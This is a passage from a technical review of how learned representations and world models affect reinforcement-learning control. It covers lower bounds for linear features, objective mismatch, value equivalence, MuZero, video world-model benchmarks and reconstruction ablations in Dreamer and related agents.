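A contrastive loss pushes the latents of different images apart, and batch normalisation rescales features using the other images in the same training batch. Both methods raised the feature rank, but neither scored as well as decorrelation. Lee and colleagues suspect that contrastive training separates successive moments of a game that ought to stay close. Across games, rank and score correlated at 0.54, and every game with a rank of 300 or less had a low score. A very low rank can also mean that the encoder has partly collapsed and lost information, so these results don't isolate the harm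 from redundancy.

In the same setting, a variational autoencoder scored 0.266, compared with 0.161 for an agent without pretraining. Its latents were therefore useful, but much less so than those of the best method. The two methods differ both in what they predict and in how they treat redundancy, so either difference could explain the gap.

More independent features may even hurt planning by latent distance. Of the models Singh examined, one with an effective rank of 18.6 reached 66% of distant goals using plain latent distance, while another with an effective rank of 67.8 reached 26%. Features unrelated to position add to the distance and can outweigh the part that reflects position. The two models also differed in their training set-up, so rank may not be the cause.

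### When Q* is almost linear in the features

A latent from which a linear function can read $Q^*$ might seem ideal for learning a policy. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that it can still leave an agent with an impossible amount of exploring. They consider tasks with $H$ steps, two actions and a total reward between 0 and 1. The agent receives features $\phi(s,a)$, a list of $d$ numbers for each state and action. For every policy $\pi$ and step $h$, some vector $\theta$ of weights satisfies

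$$\big|Q^\pi_h(s,a) - \theta^\top\phi(s,a)\big| \le \delta \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a$$

The result applies when the error $\delta$ is at least of the order of $\sqrt{H/d}$. There are then tasks in which any algorithm needs at least on the order of

$$\min\big\{|\mathcal{S}|,\; 2^H,\; \exp(d\delta^2/16)\big\}$$

trajectories to find, with probability 0.9, a policy within 1/2 of the best expected total reward. Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. The bound holds even if nothing is random and the agent knows where every action leads.

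The proof uses a tree in which each action chooses a branch and only one leaf has a reward. With 20 levels, the tree has 524,288 leaves. Each leaf gets a vector of length 1 that is almost perpendicular to all the others, with inner products of at most 0.1 in size. A lemma in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) shows that about 10,500 numbers per vector are enough. If $\theta$ is the vector of the rewarded leaf, the linear function gives 1 for that leaf and at most 0.1 in size for every other, so the features fit the values to within 0.1. But the same features would fit equally well if any other leaf held the reward, so they don't help the agent find it. The agent has to try leaves one at a time, about 262,000 on average.

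This is a worst case, and it concerns features in general rather than autoencoders. Rewards along the way, or features that place states with similar values close together, can make a task far easier. Du and colleagues also note that the difficulty disappears in ordinary supervised learning, where a fixed distribution supplies the examples. In reinforcement learning, the agent has to find the informative examples itself.

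Removing the approximation error helps in some cases. Du and colleagues cite a proof by Wen and Van Roy that the number of samples grows only polynomially if $Q^*$ is exactly linear and nothing is random. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári show in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020) that random rewards at the last step are enough to make the growth exponential again, though their construction needs a very large number of actions.

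A clear gap between the best action and the next best makes an exactly linear $Q^*$ learnable if the agent has a simulator that can start from any state. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021) prove in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* that learning can still require exponentially many samples without such a simulator. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Is Feasible for Linearly Realizable MDPs with Limited Revisiting* (2021) shows that an agent can avoid this exponential requirement if it can return to states it has already visited.

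Lattimore and colleagues instead accept a worse policy. If the values of all policies are linear to within $\delta$ and a simulator is available, a polynomial number of samples is enough to find a policy whose return is within order $\delta\sqrt{d}/(1-\gamma)^2$ of the best. This guarantee is useful only if $\delta$ is small compared with $1/\sqrt{d}$. In the tree, $\delta\sqrt{d}$ is already about 10, while the largest possible return is 1.

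*Online RL in Linearly $q^\pi$-Realizable MDPs* (Weisz and György, 2023) removes the need for a simulator when every policy's values are linear in the features. Its algorithm needs polynomially many samples and tolerates small approximation errors, but it takes too much computation to be practical. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives a computationally efficient algorithm for tasks in which the state and action determine the next state, although starting states and rewards may be random.

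## Accurate prediction and good decisions in learned world models

A world model predicts the future as well as describing the present. This seems more useful for control, since an agent that knows where each action leads can compare actions. But training still optimises the model's prediction accuracy, while the agent needs a high return. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) gave the name objective mismatch to this problem of optimising one measure in the hope that another will improve with it.

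### When an accurate model is enough

With a perfect model, an agent could compute the return of any policy. The simulation lemma extends this to nearly perfect models. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a recent version. Let $J_M(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the real environment and $J_{\hat M}(\pi)$ the return that the model predicts. Suppose the model's average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true dynamics is at most $\epsilon_M$ on data gathered by an earlier policy, and $\pi$ diverges from that earlier policy by at most $\epsilon_\pi$ in any state. If no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in size, then

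$$\big|J_{\hat M}(\pi) - J_M(\pi)\big| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(\sqrt{\epsilon_M} + 2\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}\Big)$$

The bound is a good reason to want accuracy, but it is very loose. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 100. Even if the policy is identical to the one that gathered the data, guaranteeing an error below 1 requires $\epsilon_M$ to be below about 5 billionths. A network of limited size may never reach that accuracy, however much data it has. Training is also meant to change the policy, and the second term grows as the policy moves away from the one that gathered the data.

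### Likelihood and return in two control tasks

Lambert and colleagues measured how closely prediction accuracy and return are related. They used PETS, an algorithm that fits neural networks to recorded transitions and plans with them. Each network outputs a probability distribution over the next state, and training raises the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability density the network gives to the state that followed. To act, a planner samples many action sequences, predicts the outcome of each and chooses the one with the highest predicted reward. The agents received the true state instead of images, so the results do not depend on the quality of an encoder.

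One task was cartpole, in which a cart must balance a pole and a good controller earns a reward of about 180. The other was half cheetah, in which a two-legged simulated robot runs and a good controller earns over 10,000. Lambert and colleagues collected 1,000 models for cartpole and 2,400 for half cheetah. They calculated each model's log-likelihood on three datasets: one from an expert controller, one from PETS itself, and one covering the whole range of states and actions. They also averaged the reward each model's planner earned over ten trials.

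On the expert data, models with a higher likelihood tended to lead to more reward. This relationship weakened as the data covered more of the range, and there was no clear trend on the third dataset. Accuracy therefore mattered mainly in the states that a good controller visits. Calculating likelihood over whole trajectories, instead of randomly shuffled transitions, slightly strengthened its correlation with reward.

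When Lambert and colleagues trained cartpole models on the third dataset, reward peaked and later declined, while prediction error on held-out data was still falling slowly after 500 epochs. Choosing the model with the lowest held-out error would therefore have missed the best controller.

They then deliberately searched for a model with high likelihood but low reward. They started from a cartpole model with a log-likelihood of 4.827, with which the planner earned a reward of 176. An evolutionary search adjusted only the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to minimize the reward, with a large penalty if the likelihood dropped. The reward fell to 98 in five trials, while the likelihood rose slightly. Along an expert trajectory, the planner chose similar actions with both models except around time step 25. This shows that likelihood doesn't determine reward, even in a very simple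 task. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the search was designed to find one.

As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues multiplied the training loss of each transition by a weight

$$\omega = c\,e^{-d^*}$$

where $d^*$ is the transition's distance from the nearest point on an expert trajectory and $c$ is a constant. This improved cartpole results when training data were scarce, but made them more variable when data were plentiful. Training only on points very close to the expert trajectory made the controller worse, because the planner is partly random and strays into states the model has never seen. The method also requires a good trajectory in advance, which an agent that still has to learn the task doesn't have. Weighting transitions by their reward would avoid that requirement, but Lambert and colleagues expect it to concentrate accuracy near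 the goal and neglect the route to it.

### Why the more accurate model can choose worse

Likelihood weights every recorded transition equally, but a decision depends only on how the actions rank by predicted value. A small error that swaps the best two actions therefore changes the decision, while a much larger error that raises every action's predicted value by the same amount does not.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three states and two actions, $a$ and $b$. The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it enters state 1, including when it stays there. From states 2 and 3, both actions lead directly to state 1. From state 1, each action leads to the next state with the probabilities below. The models are too simple to represent these probabilities exactly because they must give states 1 and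 3 the same probability.

| | $a$: to 1, 2, 3 | $b$: to 1, 2, 3 | Action chosen in state 1 | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | $a$ | 0.71 |
| Model A | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | $b$ | 0.63 |
| Model B | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | $a$ | 0.71 |

Model A has the highest likelihood that any such model can reach. Model B is far less accurate, with a squared error of 0.42 for action $a$, compared with 0.18 for model A. It assigns zero probability to state 2, which follows action $a$ 40% of the time, and a probability of 0.5 to state 3, which never follows it. But only the probability of returning to state 1 affects the reward, and model B's estimate of that probability is closer to the true value, so using model B leads to the better action.

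Planning makes matters worse because it searches for the actions with the highest predicted values, and some predictions are high only because they are wrong. Suppose one action sequence is worth 0.7, which the model predicts exactly, and 100 others are worth 0.5 each. The model's errors on those 100 are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The planner finds the best sequence only if none of the 100 errors exceeds 0.2, which happens about 10% of the time. With 10 inferior sequences instead of 100, it finds the best one 79% of the time. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but searching more sequences gives the planner more chances to choose an overestimated one.

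Errors also accumulate over longer rollouts, since each prediction starts from the one before. If a model loses track of the ball in 1% of its predictions, the ball will be lost in about 39% of rollouts by the fiftieth step. Wei and colleagues describe how inaccurate long rollouts give the policy more errors to exploit during training.

They also note that ordinary prediction, learned from single transitions, is in principle optimal if the agent tracks how uncertain its model is and accounts for that when it acts. Doing this exactly is generally intractable, so most agents rely on approximations. Poor decisions therefore come partly from planning with an uncertain model as if it were correct.

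### Value equivalence

Wei and colleagues reviewed 46 papers that try to align how a model is trained with how it is used. One group corrects for differences between the training data and the situations the policy encounters. A second derives the model's and the policy's objectives from a single inference problem, and a third passes gradients through the planner so that both train on the same objective. The most common approach is value equivalence, which requires a model to predict accurately only what planning uses.

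The definition relies on the Bellman operator. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, this operator gives the expected reward of one step plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\; s'\sim P}\big[R(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\big]$$

Replacing $R$ and $P$ with a model's predictions gives the model's own operator, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. Grimm and colleagues call the model value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

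$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

In the three-state example, states 2 and 3 always have the same value because both lead back to state 1 with the same reward. Testing a model for planning therefore requires only one function, with value 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere. Model B minimises the squared error in the Bellman updates for that function. It isn't exactly value equivalent because it can't assign a probability above 0.5 to returning to state 1. If the true probability were 0.5 or less for both actions, an exactly value-equivalent model would exist, but maximum likelihood could still fail to find it.

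Adding policies or functions to the two sets rules out more models, until only the true model remains when the sets contain all policies and all functions. Smaller sets leave much of the model undetermined. Catch, Grimm and colleagues' version of the ball game, has 250 states and three actions, so a full transition model has 186,750 free numbers. Their bound allows up to 150,000 of these to remain free after the model matches 50 independent functions for every action. A model with limited capacity can therefore leave out whatever doesn't affect value.

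Grimm and colleagues tested this in Catch, a grid of four rooms and cartpole, using data from random actions and models of restricted capacity. Planning with models trained for value equivalence earned more reward than planning with models trained for accurate prediction, especially when the capacity limit was tight. Choosing the functions is difficult because an agent doesn't know in advance which values it will need. In some experiments they used the value functions of random policies, and in others they used functions drawn from the agent's own function class. Their agents received the state directly, and they left open whether the same loss would produce good latent representations from observations.

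### MuZero

MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learns its latents and its model together in this way. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three networks. An encoder turns recent observations into a latent, a dynamics network takes a latent and an action and returns the next latent and a reward, and a prediction network reads a value and a policy from each latent. There is no decoder, and no loss compares the latent with the true state. Training follows a recorded sequence of actions for $K=5$ steps and adds up three errors at each step:

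$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell_r(r_{t+k},\hat r_k) + \ell_v(G_{t+k},\hat v_k) + \ell_p(\pi_{t+k},\hat p_k)\Big]$$

The last term in the loss is a small penalty on the network weights. The reward target $r_{t+k}$ is the reward the agent received. In Atari games, the value target $G_{t+k}$ combines the next few rewards with a later value estimate, and in board games it is the final result. The policy target $\pi_{t+k}$ comes from a tree search, which uses the model to try out action sequences, mostly promising ones. Its choices are usually better than the policy network's, so the network learns to imitate them. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports that *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proved that a simplified version of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on a form of value-equivalence loss.

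MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero, although AlphaZero was given the rules and MuZero had to learn its own model. It kept up with AlphaZero even when each search took 10 seconds, about 100 times as long as in training. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of the human level, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier agent. Good control from images doesn't require a latent state that can reconstruct them.

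MuZero has a much weaker training signal than a model with a decoder. In the ball game, MuZero would predict only a reward, a value and three action probabilities at each step, whereas a decoder would have to match every pixel. MuZero's main Atari result took 20 billion frames, though a version that reused old data reached 731% with 200 million. Its latent state is also poorly suited to reuse with other rewards, since nothing in the loss trains it to store information that only a later task would need.

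The model may not predict even the current reward accurately for unfamiliar policies. He et al. trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for sequences of actions with the true rewards. Errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew with the number of steps, even for the agent's own policy. They were larger for action sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also very inaccurate for the better policies that the same agents learned later.

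He and colleagues then planned with the models, estimating future value from random rollouts instead of the value network. Without the policy network to guide the search, planning worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole, the same unguided search did much better with the true dynamics, so its weaker performance there was at least partly due to errors in the learned model. Guidance from the policy network kept the search near familiar actions, where the model was more accurate. Even then, planning improved on the policy network only modestly in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and not at all in Breakout.

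MuZero's loss is meant to produce a value-equivalent model, but the learned model is not value-equivalent for policies in general. He et al. suggest that models trained with reconstruction or other losses that provide a richer signal might generalise better when data are scarce, but they did not test this.

### Video models that look right

Many recent world models for robots generate video. In their survey *World Model for Robot Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the quality of a robot's predictions matters only as far as it helps the robot act. They focus on video models because these are common, but don't assume that pixels are the best basis for control. Two benchmarks measure how much such models help. Both test large video generators rather than compact latents, so they provide evidence about realistic prediction but not about what a small encoder leaves out.

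*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested each world model in the same way. An agent proposes several plans, the world model generates a video of each plan's outcome, and the agent carries out the plan whose video shows the best outcome. The table gives success rates in per cent for identifying a partly hidden object, navigating to the place shown in a photograph and handling objects with a robot arm. The base agent is a vision-language model, and "adapted" means that the video model was trained further on actions and observations from the simulator.

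| World model | Recognition | Navigation | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.27 | 35.42 | 44.5 |
| SVD | 57.71 | 40.28 | 44.0 |
| SVD, adapted | 60.98 | 43.05 | 46.5 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 55.35 | 36.81 | 44.0 |
| Cosmos-Predict2, adapted | 60.25 | 41.67 | 45.0 |
| Wan2.1 | 58.26 | 38.19 | 44.0 |
| Wan2.1, adapted | 62.61 | 45.14 | not tested |

Zhang and colleagues scored visual quality with two networks trained to predict human preferences. High scores were not reliably associated with success at recognition. The adapted SVD (1.5 billion parameters) beat the unadapted Wan2.1 (14 billion), although Wan2.1 makes attractive videos.

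Success did rise with another measure, which Zhang and colleagues call controllability. They calculate it from the visual similarity between the predicted frames and the frames that actually followed, so it measures prediction accuracy. More accurate models therefore did lead to better decisions here. How good the frames looked, regardless of whether they showed the right future, did not predict success.

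However, the adapted models in the table differed from the originals in more than controllability, since they received a panoramic view instead of an ordinary one. With an ordinary view, the adapted SVD scored 57.89% on recognition, almost the same as the original, so the panorama seems to account for most of its gain. The adapted Wan2.1 still scored 62.25% with an ordinary view, so its gain came mainly from the training. The navigation results are less certain because they come from only 144 episodes, of which Wan2.1 succeeded in 55 before adaptation and 65 after.

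In this benchmark, recognition rose from 53.36% to 60.98% when the search used 11 predictions per episode from the adapted SVD instead of 3. Exploiting the model's errors is evidently not a serious problem with so few candidates. The models helped least in manipulation, where predictions must get contact and motion right. Unadapted models did not improve the vision-language agent there, although the adapted SVD raised a weaker base policy from 24.0% to 44.7%.

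*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 14 models on 16 measures of video quality, including appearance, physical plausibility and instruction following. The combined score correlated at 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with the models' usefulness for generating robot training data and only 0.360 with their success as planners. In the planning test, another network translated the video model's internal features into robot actions. The table compares the six models in that test with $\pi_{0.5}$, a robot policy trained on real data.

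| Model | Image quality (0–1) | Adjust a bottle | Click a bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie Envisioner | 0.23 | 10% | 20% |
| TesserAct | 0.33 | 1% | 35% |
| RoboMaster | 0.35 | 8% | 20% |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.39 | 12% | 20% |
| Vidar | 0.41 | 2% | 19% |
| WoW | 0.46 | 20% | 21% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ policy | not applicable | 77% | 66% |

Genie Envisioner had the worst image quality of all 14 models but planned better than Vidar. Of the six models in the planning test, WoW had the best image quality and the highest average success. With so few models, a correlation of 0.360 is compatible with true values from about −0.6 to 0.9. The test also didn't include Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, the two models people rated highest overall. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that today's video models plan poorly, but weak evidence about how planning depends on video quality.

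Shang and colleagues also used two models in place of a simulator to estimate how often each of five robot policies would succeed. CtrlWorld's estimates tracked the simulator's results closely, and those from Cosmos-Predict 2.5 tracked them less closely. CtrlWorld had lower image quality (0.35 against 0.45) but reproduced the robot arm's path more accurately (0.48 against 0.29). Both models overestimated the policies' success, perhaps because the models had overfitted to recordings of successful attempts. A planner that relied on either model would sometimes choose actions that succeed only in the generated video.

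## Where reconstruction helps policy learning

Learning to reconstruct observations can improve the latent state a policy uses, even when the world model plans badly. The most direct test is to remove the image loss from a working agent and compare returns. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) did this with DreamerV2 on 55 Atari games in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*. When the encoder no longer learned from the image loss, the agent could hardly play.

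### Stopping the image gradients in DreamerV2

DreamerV2 trains its encoder with four losses, which penalise errors in reconstructing the observation, errors in predicting the reward, errors in predicting the end of the episode, and latents that the model failed to predict. The policy and value function learn from imagined rollouts, and their gradients never reach the encoder.

To switch off one of these losses for the encoder, Hafner and colleagues stopped its gradient. The gradient of an error gives the direction in which each weight has to change to reduce that error. A stop-gradient function, written sg, leaves its input unchanged but has a derivative of zero:

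$$\operatorname{sg}(z) = z \qquad\quad \frac{\partial\,\operatorname{sg}(z)}{\partial z} = 0$$

A decoder that receives $\operatorname{sg}(z)$ still learns to reconstruct the image as well as the latent allows, but its loss no longer updates the encoder. Similarly, a reward predictor behind a stop-gradient still supplies rewards for imagined rollouts, so the policy can still learn from those rollouts.

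The table gives results after 200 million frames per game. Two scores tie if they are within 5% of each other. The human scale sets random play at 0 and a professional player at 1. The record scale sets the human world record at 1 and caps higher scores at 1.

| | Full agent | No image gradients | No reward gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games better than the full agent | | 3 | 15 |
| Games worse | | 51 | 22 |
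| Games tied | | 1 | 18 |
| Median on the human scale | 1.64 | 0.04 | 1.68 |
| Mean on the record scale | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.24 |

The agent thus played above the human level when its encoder received no reward gradients, but almost never did so without image gradients. Removing reward gradients did lower the mean human-normalized score from 11.33 to 6.18, but a few games that the human professional played badly dominate that mean.

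The result is strong evidence that DreamerV2 needs its image loss, but it doesn't show whether reconstruction is better than other objectives, because the image loss was removed without being replaced. With the same 200 million frames, the version of MuZero that reused old data reached a median of 731% of the human level without a decoder, compared with 215% for the final DreamerV2. But MuZero used about eight times as much accelerator time, and the two agents played under somewhat different rules.

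Reward gradients had little effect partly because of how DreamerV2 weights its losses. Ma and colleagues found that its reward loss was far smaller than its image loss, so stopping the reward gradient removed an already weak signal. The reward also influenced which images the encoder was trained on. Each agent collected its own training images while trying to score points, so even an encoder without reward gradients learned mostly from situations that a score-seeking player reaches.

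Because 15 games improved without the reward gradient, Hafner and colleagues suggest that latents not tied to past rewards may generalise better to new situations. The differences were small, so this remains a conjecture. DreamerV2 matched or beat four agents without world models on most games, but not on Video Pinball, where the ball covers a single pixel. Hafner and colleagues suspect that the reconstruction loss did too little to make the encoder represent the ball, which would fit the pixel account of why reconstruction fails.

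### Later Dreamers and DIAMOND

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, repeated the experiment with DreamerV3 on 14 varied tasks. They stopped the reconstruction gradients in one variant and the reward and value prediction gradients in another. Performance again depended mostly on reconstruction, even though value prediction now gave the encoder an additional signal about the task.

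DreamerV3 also shows that a decoder works best when something else limits what the latent keeps. According to Hafner and colleagues, earlier world models needed a strong penalty on unpredictable latents in three-dimensional scenes full of irrelevant detail, but a weak one in games with static backgrounds, where single pixels may matter. DreamerV3 uses a small penalty and switches it off whenever it falls below about 1.44 bits. With the same settings throughout, the agent learned more than 150 tasks, including finding diamonds in Minecraft, which requires a sequence of 12 items and offers few rewards along the way.

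Dreamer 4 relies on reconstruction even more heavily, since its first stage uses neither actions nor rewards. Because this is a design choice and not another ablation, measuring what reconstruction contributes would require training the same agent with a different first stage.

*Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) introduced DIAMOND, an agent that trains its policy on generated frames instead of a compact latent. A diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in steps, predicts each frame. With about two hours of play in each of 26 Atari games, DIAMOND achieved a mean human-normalized score of 1.46, the best at the time for an agent trained entirely inside a world model. Alonso and colleagues attribute this partly to better visual detail. In frames from IRIS, an earlier world model, an enemy sometimes turned into a reward or vice versa. Such an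 error covers only a few pixels but would teach the policy the wrong response.

DIAMOND and IRIS differ in more than image quality, and results from a policy that receives whole frames don't show how well a policy would learn from a small latent. The example is a reason to predict images accurately, but it also supports the case against reconstruction, because the mistake would barely change an error averaged over all pixels.

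### Why images help when rewards are rare

The gap in training signal between images and rewards is widest early in training. If a randomly moving paddle catches the ball in one out of ten 20-step rounds, 1,000 recorded steps contain five rewards. At DreamerV2's resolution of 64 by 64 grey pixels, the same steps contain about four million pixel values for the decoder to match.

Without the reconstruction loss, the remaining losses may also let the latent collapse to a constant. Until the first catch, a constant latent would be enough to predict every reward and every next latent. Only the prediction of when the episode ends would favour a more informative latent, one that tracks the ball's height rather than its column. The reconstruction loss rules out a constant latent from the start, because a decoder with a constant input can output only one average image.

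This account fits the Dreamer results, but those experiments did not vary how often rewards arrive. Tomar and colleagues came closer to testing it with the ball-in-cup task, where reconstructing the moving parts of the scene made learning possible before the first reward.

### Two ablations of related world models

A decoder is not the only protection against collapse. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained an encoder and a dynamics predictor on recorded images and actions, with no rewards and no decoder. Their loss has two terms:

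$$L = \|\hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda\,\text{SIGReg}(Z)$$

The first term is the error in predicting the next latent. SIGReg computes the second by projecting a batch of latents $Z$ onto 1,024 random directions. In each direction, it penalises any departure from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If all latents were the same, they would have no spread in any direction, so the penalty would be large.

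Maes and colleagues tested the effect of adding a decoder in Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. The agent receives its goal as an image. A planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted final latents are closest to the goal's latent, and samples again around those. The planner succeeded in 96.0 ± 2.8% of trials with the original model and 86.0 ± 7.5% when they added a reconstruction loss. They suggest that the extra loss may make the model encode visual details irrelevant to control.

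The gap is about five of the 50 test trajectories. Other modest changes to the model lowered success by about as much. Success fell to 86.7% with a larger predictor, and to 85.3% when Maes and colleagues raised the predictor's dropout rate (the share of its units randomly switched off during training) from 0.1 to 0.2. Part of the loss may therefore come from changing a well-tuned system rather than from reconstruction itself.

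In Push-T, the encoder kept the relevant information without a decoder. Linear probe estimates had correlations of 0.97 with the agent's true position, 0.99 with the block's position, and 0.90 with the block's angle. The latents were less complete in a three-dimensional task with a robot arm and a cube. A probe still recovered the cube's position almost perfectly, but the correlations were only 0.09 for the cube's rotation and 0.12 for the gripper's. A reconstruction loss might help an encoder keep such details in tasks where the robot has to grasp an object at a particular angle.

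In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built on LeWorldModel and found that a decoder helped. Their method, LS-MBPO, improves the actions of a frozen, pretrained vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. This network proposes 50 actions at a time. A small policy uses the current latent to correct the next five actions, and the world model then predicts the resulting latent. This repeats until the 50 actions run out. A detector checks each predicted latent and gives a reward of 1 if it classifies the task as complete and 0 if not.

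This training raised the policy's success rate from 52.0% to 71.2% on LIBERO Long, a set of ten long manipulation tasks. The policy improved less when Tang and colleagues trained the world model without the image loss.

The decoded images had limited fidelity. When Tang and colleagues gave them to the frozen network to obtain new proposals during a rollout, success fell. The decoder evidently helped by changing what the latent contained, since its images were a poor substitute for camera images.

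They suggest that the conflict with LeWorldModel arises because planning may work best with a compact latent that leaves out visual detail, whereas a policy and a value function may benefit from richer information about objects and their surroundings. This is a hypothesis, and the two experiments differ in several other ways.

| | LeWorldModel, Push-T | LS-MBPO, LIBERO Long |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Two-dimensional, one view | Three-dimensional, several cameras |
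| Main training data | 20,000 expert episodes | 200 episodes per task, with noise in the actions |
| Source of actions | A planner that minimises latent distance to a goal image | A trained policy that corrects a pretrained network |
| Prediction during training | One step ahead | Several steps, reusing its own predictions |
| Additional target | None | The robot's own sensor readings |

A more specific explanation is that the planner relies on latent distance. SIGReg pushes the latent towards equal variance in every direction, so an irrelevant feature can count as much in the distance to the goal as the block's position does. The planner's fixed formula cannot discount that feature, but a trained policy can learn to ignore it. Researchers could separate this explanation from the other differences by training one world model with a decoder and one without, then using both for planning and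 for policy learning on the same task.

In another comparison, Tang and colleagues found that policies succeeded more often when the predicted images were more accurate. They trained the dynamics predictor in three ways, each time with a decoder, and measured how closely the decoded predictions matched the real images over 100 steps. The three versions had average peak signal-to-noise ratios of 18.5, 25.7 and 27.9 dB and success rates of 61.4%, 68.0% and 71.2%, respectively. Since only the predictor's training changed, better predictions probably explain both the more accurate images and the higher success rates.

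### Predicting images as well as latents

Most of these comparisons treat image prediction and latent prediction as alternatives. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, combined them in an agent called OG-SPR. It predicts the next image and the latents of the next five steps. It uses these predictions only to train the encoder, alongside the value function's loss, and not for planning. Two small linear layers, called adapters, keep the latent-prediction loss from acting directly on the features that the agent shares between its tasks.

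Liu and colleagues trained each version five times on 28 simulated robot tasks with plain backgrounds. Scores in the table are normalised so that random play is 0 and DrQ-v2 is 1. The last column averages only the middle half of the tasks, which limits the influence of extreme scores.

| Version | Mean return (out of 1,000) | Normalised mean | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both predictions | 626 | 5.05 | 1.61 |
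| No image prediction | 615 | 4.29 | 1.63 |
| No latent prediction | 608 | 2.62 | 1.26 |
| Both, without adapters | 597 | 3.73 | 1.39 |

Image prediction helped modestly. It added 11 points to the mean return but did not improve the score for the middle half of the tasks. The improvement in the normalised mean looks larger, but tasks on which DrQ-v2 hardly scores can dominate that measure. On the humanoid walking task, for instance, DrQ-v2 scored 2, OG-SPR scored 12 without image prediction, and the full agent scored 15. Without the adapters, using both losses gave a lower mean return than either loss alone, although both normalised scores were still higher than with image prediction alone.

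The effect also varied by task. On the cheetah task, the agent that predicted only images scored 854, compared with 780 for the full agent and 684 for the one that predicted only latents. Yet when linear probes estimated the cheetah's joint positions and velocities from each agent's latents, the error was about 100 times higher for the image-only agent than for the other two. Its policy evidently used information that linear probes could not recover.

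Latents from an autoencoder can also be useful for imitation learning. The system in *PLaW-VLA* (2026) learns from recorded robot actions and predicts two future latents, which help it choose actions. These latents normally come from V-JEPA 2, a frozen encoder trained to predict the latents of hidden parts of videos. The paper also tests latents from the Cosmos variational autoencoder, which was trained by reconstruction.

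| Source of latents | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 97.40% | 72.70% |
| Cosmos autoencoder | 96.65% | 70.93% |

LIBERO-Plus tests the policy under changes it was not trained on, such as different lighting, layouts and camera positions. V-JEPA 2 did better on both benchmarks, but the gaps are smaller than the differences between saved versions of the same model. Between 30,000 and 50,000 training updates, success with V-JEPA 2 varied by 0.93 percentage points on LIBERO. On LIBERO-Plus, it was 2.08 points lower at 50,000 updates than at 30,000.

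This is a lenient test of the autoencoder's latents. The policy also receives the current camera images through a vision-language model, which can supply details that the latents lack. When the researchers hid all the predicted latents from the trained policy, it still succeeded in 93.05% of LIBERO trials. Imitation also provides a target action for every recorded step, so the policy does not have to learn from rare rewards.

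### Conditions that favour reconstruction

Reconstruction tends to work better when the relevant objects are large, and this condition has the most direct support. Ferraro and colleagues and Morihira and colleagues each shrank an object and found that agents with decoders did worse. These tests show when reconstruction becomes harmful, but not whether it beats the alternatives when objects are large. With objects of normal size, the decoder-free R2-Dreamer did about as well as DreamerV3, which has a decoder.

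Direct tests also suggest that plain backgrounds matter. Dreamer kept up with Li's decoder-free agent against plain backgrounds but fell behind it against natural video. In an ablation by Liu and colleagues, image prediction gave a small average gain in plain scenes. Yarats and colleagues improved soft actor-critic in similar scenes by adding an autoencoder.

The evidence about rare rewards is less direct. In grid worlds with rare rewards, Ni and colleagues' agents did better when they learned to predict observations, but that comparison does not show that the advantage shrinks as rewards become more frequent. Testing this would require varying the frequency of rewards within a single task.

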